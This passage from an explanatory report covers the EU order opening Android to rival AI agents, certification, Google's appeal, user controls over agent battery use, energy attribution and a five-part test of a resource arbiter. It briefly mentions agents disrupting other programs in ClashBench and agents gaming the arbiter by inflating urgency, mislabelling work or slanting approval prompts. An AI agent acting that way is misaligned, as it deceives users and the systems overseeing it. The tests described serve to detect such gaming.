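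This objection has some force for system models, which cost a lot to train. It is weaker for background time and for a rival's right to run its own model, because the memory and battery belong to the person who bought the phone. A rival that brings its own model uses Google's operating system but doesn't free-ride on Google's model.

Gruber predicts that new features will arrive late in the EU or not at all, because Google will need extra time to make each new function available to others. He thinks the most likely outcome is that no major agent will use the new access, because it exists only in one region. As a precedent, he cites the system Apple built to let other companies' browser engines run on iPhones in the EU, which no company has used. He thinks it least likely that Google will withdraw or weaken Gemini in Europe, and he is unsure whether the decision would permit it. Withdrawing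 or weakening Gemini would satisfy a simple test of equality but make every user's phone less capable.

On incentives, the Commission answers that competition and innovation can develop only if other companies can offer an agent as powerful as Google's, and that this requires equally deep access. Bruegel (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank, also argues that regulation is necessary to give rivals equivalent access. It favours rules set in advance because an ordinary competition case can take a decade to produce a remedy. By then, most users may have settled on the agent that came with their phone.

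Neither side has results yet, because the measures haven't taken effect. The case for some rule is still strong, because most people have one phone and can't easily move to another platform when a rival's agent runs slowly. It is less clear how far the rule should go, but equal queues and published budgets carry much less risk than letting an unfamiliar agent operate a banking app.

### Who certifies the rivals

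The decision partly reflects this difference in risk. Google may require agents to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before they can use any of five sensitive features:

- screen automation
- direct actions in other apps
- control of system settings
- central access to the data that apps store on the phone
- continuous use of the user's context to make suggestions

None of the three resource features is on the list. An agent doesn't need certification to run its own model or work in the background, so the arbiter's ordinary limits have to control how much memory and energy it uses. Gruber's statement that Google may apply no checks or oversight to rival agents is wrong for the five listed features.

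Google and independent certifiers will assess applications and must finish each assessment within four weeks. But according to a Wolters Kluwer commentary, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an agent based on a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm to users. The decision doesn't define how strong this evidence has to be, according to the commentary.

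Some of the criteria are also vague enough that two competent assessors could disagree about whether an agent meets them. An applicant may have to show that its agent has "advanced reasoning capabilities" and is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". A narrow agent such as the price watcher might be safe because it does very little, yet fail a test of advanced reasoning. Services that aren't AI agents can apply through a separate process.

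The commentary's main criticism is that this gives Google back a discretion that the Commission refused Apple in March 2025. The Commission wrote then that a gatekeeper couldn't be left to decide which companies benefit from access. It also rejected trust as a reason for exclusion, because outsiders can't verify a gatekeeper's opinion of a competitor. Several of the new criteria come close to a judgement of trust because they concern the developer's reputation and security practices.

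A stricter approach is defensible for agents because they can do more damage than the headphones and watches in the Apple case. In *ClashBench*, for example, some agents disrupted other programs. That risk justifies testing agents, but it doesn't justify putting a competitor in charge of the tests. Certifiers chosen by the Commission would reduce the conflict of interest, and so would requiring Gemini to pass the same tests. The April draft said that Google's integrity measures had to apply equally to its own services.

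Outsiders will also get less information than under the draft, which would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final decision requires a public version of the final report on each feature, but of the other reports only if the Commission asks. Rivals are often the first to notice unequal treatment, so this change makes problems harder to catch early.

### Deadlines and the court case

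The draft would have required most features by 1 January 2027. The final decision allows more time:

| Date | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification and consult on them |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 at the latest | Provide the features in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 at the latest | Let several companies' wake words run at once, in Android 19 |

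Google Ireland and Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in whole or in part (case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert. Google's Oliver Bethell said the Android decision would "weaken vital security protections", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Sood (2026) reports in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* that Google is also challenging a separate order to share search data.

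The case was still pending in early December 2026. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend an EU decision, so Google has to keep preparing for the deadlines unless the court grants a suspension. Even if the decision survives, it applies only to Android in the EU. Apple's iOS falls under the same article of the DMA, but the Commission has not yet issued comparable measures for agents on iPhones.

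## How users set limits and check that they hold

An arbiter that treats all companies equally still needs information on how much a particular user cares about cheap fares, sorted mail or a battery that lasts until bedtime. Users can provide it by ranking their agents, ranking purposes such as health and travel, setting budgets, approving requests one at a time, or letting the system learn from their behaviour.

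### Rankings and budgets

Ranking agents takes the least effort. The user orders the four agents once and places each new one when installing it. But a single agent's jobs can differ in importance more than the agents do. The mail sorter handles both newsletters and notices of flight gate changes, and a ranking of agents gives them the same priority. A ranking also decides only which agent goes first, so if just one agent has work, it runs even when the user would prefer that none did.

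If users rank purposes rather than agents, they can replace one price-watching agent with another without redoing the ranking. The difficulty is deciding which purpose a job serves. A search for cheap fares could count as travel or shopping, and an agent that labels its own jobs will tend to pick whichever ranks higher.

Budgets limit the total, which neither ranking does, but their units mean little to most people. The settings screen could translate them into battery life. If the phone draws half a watt when no agent is working, the price watcher's 0.4 watt-hours a day reduce battery life by 48 minutes. A budget that suits an ordinary week may also be far too small during a week of travel, and few users will remember to change it.

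### Habitual approval

Approving each request would take the user four minutes a day on the example phone, though it seems to give the most control. The daily budgets cover 37 price checks and 11 email threads, which would mean 48 prompts. Each prompt would take 5 seconds, as long as a price check takes to run.

The larger problem is that people stop reading the prompts. If a user would agree to 49 of every 50 requests, tapping "yes" without looking is the right answer 98% of the time. But a user who reads only one prompt in five and taps "yes" on the rest will approve four out of five of the requests they would have refused, and the phone will record their consent to each one.

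An arbiter can keep prompts rare by asking the user only when a request would break a limit they have set or when the agent's action can't be undone. The arbiter should write the prompt itself, including how much of the resource the request would use, because an agent seeking approval may slant the wording. It should treat no answer as a refusal.

The prompt should also make clear how long the answer lasts. Android 17's November update does this for apps that want to install other apps (Tim, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2 Released for Pixel Devices!*). "Only this time" expires after the installation, while "Always allow" ends the prompts from that source. For agents, an option in between, such as "until nine tonight", would be useful, because a user who is tired of prompts may otherwise grant permanent permission to get rid of one question.

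Google doesn't currently ask users about the battery its shared model uses. When Muntenescu and Gaymond discussed what would happen if a hundred apps shared that model, Gaymond imagined a prompt asking whether the user wants an app to consume so much quota. He compared the model's battery use to that of GPS, which people accept when they find the feature worth it. The comparison is a good argument for asking users about an agent's total use, since nobody approves GPS readings one by one.

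### Learning from behaviour

A system that learns from behaviour needs no initial input from the user, but it can mistake a temporary need for a lasting preference. Someone planning a holiday may open every fare alert within seconds for two weeks. If the arbiter raises the price-watching agent's priority in response, the agent may keep that priority long after the user has booked.

PowerLens waits for the same correction on three days, which would filter out one unusual evening but not a two-week search for flights. A lack of corrections is also hard to interpret. PowerLens's users reversed fewer of its changes over time, which could mean that the settings improved or that some people got tired of correcting them.

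A safer system would propose what it has learned, with an end date: "You've been opening fare alerts quickly. Give them priority until 20 December?" The user also needs to be able to see and delete the rules the system has already learned. Triggs (2026), in *The more we learn about Android Halo, the more worried I become*, asks whether users will be able to wipe an agent's memory of their calendar and email. The same question applies to learned priorities, because they can also reveal an illness or a planned trip.

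### A fare that expires at three o'clock

At 2:00 p.m., the example phone has 20% of its charge (3.8 watt-hours) left, and the user wants it to last until 9:00 p.m. The phone draws half a watt, so it needs 3.5 watt-hours to last those seven hours, which leaves 0.3 watt-hours for agents. The price watcher now reports that a cheap fare will expire at 3:00 p.m.

Checking that the fare is still available uses only about 0.01 watt-hours. Comparing it with other dates and preparing the booking in the airline's app uses much more. If this runs the model for 200 seconds at 9 watts, it uses 0.5 watt-hours, and the phone's battery runs out at about 8:35 instead of 9:35.

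| What the user has stated | What the arbiter does with the full job |
|---|---|
| Agents in order: health, mail, prices, photos | Runs it, because no higher-ranked agent has work waiting. |
| Purposes in order: a working phone, health, travel, shopping | Refuses it, because it would cut into the first purpose. |
| A budget of 0.4 Wh a day for the price watcher | Refuses it, but would also refuse it on a full battery. |
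| A reserve that lasts until 9:00 | Refuses it, because only 0.3 Wh is free. |
| Approval of each request | Asks. If the user doesn't see the prompt by 3:00, the fare is gone. |
| Nothing, so the system relies on past behaviour | Runs it, because the user opened the last ten fare alerts at once, though at home with the phone charging. |

The ranking of purposes works here only because the user listed a working phone as a purpose, which most people probably wouldn't think to do. The reserve is the most direct way to state the wish. But only the prompt lets the user account for something the phone can't detect, such as a power bank in their bag.

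The methods therefore work best together. The reserve applies by default, a ranking determines which agents may use the rest, and the arbiter asks the user about exceptions. In this case, it would first use 0.01 watt-hours to confirm the fare, since the price watcher's maker may earn a commission and the agent could easily claim that a fare is about to expire. It would then ask once: "This fare ends at 3:00. If the agent prepares the booking, your phone will last until about 8:35. Go ahead?"

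A "yes" should authorise only 0.5 watt-hours, even if the job needs more, because agents often underestimate what they need. If the price watcher reaches that limit, the arbiter stops it at the next safe point and asks the user again. The user could also book by hand. Five minutes at an extra 2 watts for the screen and the app would use about 0.17 watt-hours, which fits within the reserve.

### Charging the agent that asked

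Users can check a limit only if the phone's records show what each agent used. This is harder when agents share a model, because most of the computing happens in the service that runs it. Suppose that in one day the model uses 0.5 watt-hours for the mail sorter, 0.3 for the price watcher and 0.9 for the photo indexer, which is three times the indexer's budget. If the phone charges energy to whichever program ran the calculation, the battery screen lists 1.7 watt-hours under the model service and almost nothing under the agents. The user can't tell that the photo indexer is responsible, and may turn off the model for every agent. An arbiter that relied on the same record would never enforce the indexer's budget.

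According to Jetstream's *Android AICore*, an analysis of the service's app file, Android used to list the processor, memory and battery use under AICore when the Recorder app summarised a recording. A version released on 22 March 2026 added a permission, ATTRIBUTE_WORK_TO_OTHER_APPS, that lets AICore assign such work to the app that requested it.

Gaymond's statement that AICore can attribute battery use to apps is consistent with this finding. But the permission shows only that AICore is allowed to do so. Neither source includes measurements of how accurately it attributes battery use, or explains how it divides the use that several apps share.

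The phone needs a rule for dividing this shared energy use among agents. If the model generates a token for each of two agents in a single pass, assigning the full energy to both would count it twice, while assigning it all to the first would leave out the second's share. Splitting it equally is simple and keeps the total correct, but an agent's recorded use then depends partly on which others are running. The energy for keeping the model loaded belongs to no single agent, so the phone could list it separately, as long as that entry stays small.

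A useful record would also separate work the user requested from work the agent started itself, and show how often the arbiter delayed or refused the agent and under which limit. None of this requires keeping the user's text. Muntenescu and Gaymond explain that AICore doesn't retain prompts or answers after processing a request. The phone can still store the time, the energy used and the agent's name.

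### What Android Halo shows

Android Authority (2026) reported in May that Google had also announced Android Halo, a live status indicator for agents at the top of the screen, along with plans for a Privacy Dashboard that tracks AI activity. The indicator appears when an agent takes on a task, starts a live conversation or sends a message, according to Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo*. It will work with Google's own agent, Gemini Spark, and "other supported agents".

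Agents will also be able to ask questions and present results in the status bar, according to Android Authority's *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (2026). This could make approvals more convenient, but also more frequent. If every agent can ask questions there, the arbiter needs to limit questions as well as energy use.

Halo would help a user notice that the price watcher is working when it should be idle. Google's description doesn't mention energy, memory or time spent waiting, so Halo alone wouldn't show whether the agent is within its budget or has displaced another agent. Halo also may not cover every agent. Triggs pointed out in July that Google hadn't documented how users could select other companies' agents or what requirements those agents would have to meet. An agent that Halo doesn't support could use the battery without appearing in the status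 bar.

TuttoAndroid's *Google potrebbe essere già al lavoro per risolvere una criticità* (2026) describes a setting in development that would also let users hide the indicator icon. The setting is reasonable for people who find the icon distracting, but the phone should keep recording what agents do while it is hidden.

Google had promised Halo for "later this year", but it had probably not reached users by early December 2026. At the end of August, neither Halo nor the new dashboard was available (Mehta, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*). The test version had a new settings page for "agents that can access info or take actions within apps", but the page was still empty.

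The finished update came out for Google's Pixel phones on 10 November. Tim describes its new status bar settings, with switches for the battery percentage, mute and vibrate icons but none for Halo. Google released another set of Android features on 2 December. The summary in 携帯総合研究所's *12月のAndroid Dropアップデート配信開始* (2026) lists photo sharing between nearby phones, scam detection and family controls, but not Halo.

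### An acceptance test in five parts

The company that wrote the arbiter also makes the status icons and battery screens, so they aren't an independent check on it. An independent tester can check the arbiter by measuring its behavior under load. The pass marks below are illustrative and would need adjusting for a real phone.

| What the tester measures | Pass mark | What failure indicates |
|---|---|---|
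| The slowest 1% of the user's responses, with no background agents and with four | At most 25% slower with four | Background work that can't stop quickly, a model that has to reload, or heat |
| The longest wait of a background job | 10 minutes for small jobs; large ones progress by the end of the next overnight charge | Starvation, or a stuck task that is holding a resource |
| One agent's average wait when it is honest and when it inflates urgency | At most 5% shorter when it inflates | An arbiter that trusts the agent's labels |
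| The energy charged to agents and the energy measured | Total within 10%, each agent within 15% | Costs that stay with the shared service or go to the wrong agent |
| Waits for the maker's agent and a rival's after they swap places under equal load | Average and slowest 1% within 10% | Preference for the maker's agent, or a neutral-looking rule with the same effect |

All five parts should use recorded requests, so that every run contains the same work. The tester should warm up the phone first, because heat slows it down. Alternating between the conditions also helps, because if all the runs without agents came first, a warmer phone could make the agents look worse than they are.

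**The user's slowest responses.** The slowest 1% of 100 responses is a single response, so 1,000 requests is a more reasonable number for measuring it. At one request every 30 seconds, each test condition takes more than eight hours, which the tester can spread over several battery charges.

Suppose 99% of answers begin within 2.2 seconds when no agents are running in the background. The phone passes if 99% of answers begin within 2.75 seconds when four agents are busy. This limit is demanding but realistic, since XSched achieved similar results for urgent tasks on other accelerators.

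The length of the delay helps identify the cause. Extra waits of up to 10 seconds suggest the NPU is finishing whole background prompts before it starts on the user's. Waits of around 2.5 seconds suggest the phone has unloaded the 2 GB model and is reading it back from storage. If the delays grow steadily during the session, heat is the likely cause, and the arbiter has to cut background work earlier.

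**The longest background wait** should count only the time the arbiter holds a job back, not time spent waiting for a website or a new daily budget. If background agents are guaranteed 5% of the NPU, a picture that normally takes 2.5 seconds should take about 50 seconds, so a limit of 10 minutes is generous. The health monitor needs a much stricter limit, perhaps one second, because it may be responding to a fall.

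The test for inflated urgency has the price watcher run the same 40 checks twice, once honestly marking only the two urgent ones as urgent and once marking all 40. Each run should cover a simulated week, because an arbiter that keeps accounts may take a day or more to correct for a false claim.

An arbiter could pass by ignoring urgency, so the tester should also check that the two urgent jobs in the honest run wait no more than half as long as the routine ones. Other kinds of gaming, such as splitting one agent into three or labelling background work as a user request, need separate runs.

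**Attributed and measured energy.** The tester connects a power meter to the phone and measures an hour without agents, then an hour with them. Suppose the phone uses 0.5 watt-hours without agents and 2.0 with them, so the agents account for 1.5. If the phone attributes only 1.2 to them in total, 20% is missing and the phone fails the test. If the missing 0.3 appears under the model service, the phone isn't attributing that energy to the agents that used the service. If it doesn't appear anywhere, the phone's own energy estimate is probably too low.

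A total can be correct even when the figures for individual agents are wrong, for instance if the system counts some of the photo indexer's work as the mail sorter's. Running each agent alone would reveal this.

To test whether the phone favors its maker's agent over a rival's, the two agents send identical requests to the same model at the same priority, then swap identities. The NPU should be about 80% busy, because a tester could miss a difference in priority on a nearly idle phone.

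The tester then repeats the comparison with each agent using its own company's model. If a gap appears only in this second round, the queue is probably fair, and the maker's advantage comes from having its model already loaded.

Outsiders can't run a rival's agent under the device maker's identity, so this part of the test requires the maker's cooperation or an order from a regulator enforcing equal access. Without either, a tester can still give the maker's agent and the rival's agent the same task and time them. But if the rival's agent is slower, the delay could come from its own software as easily as from the arbiter.
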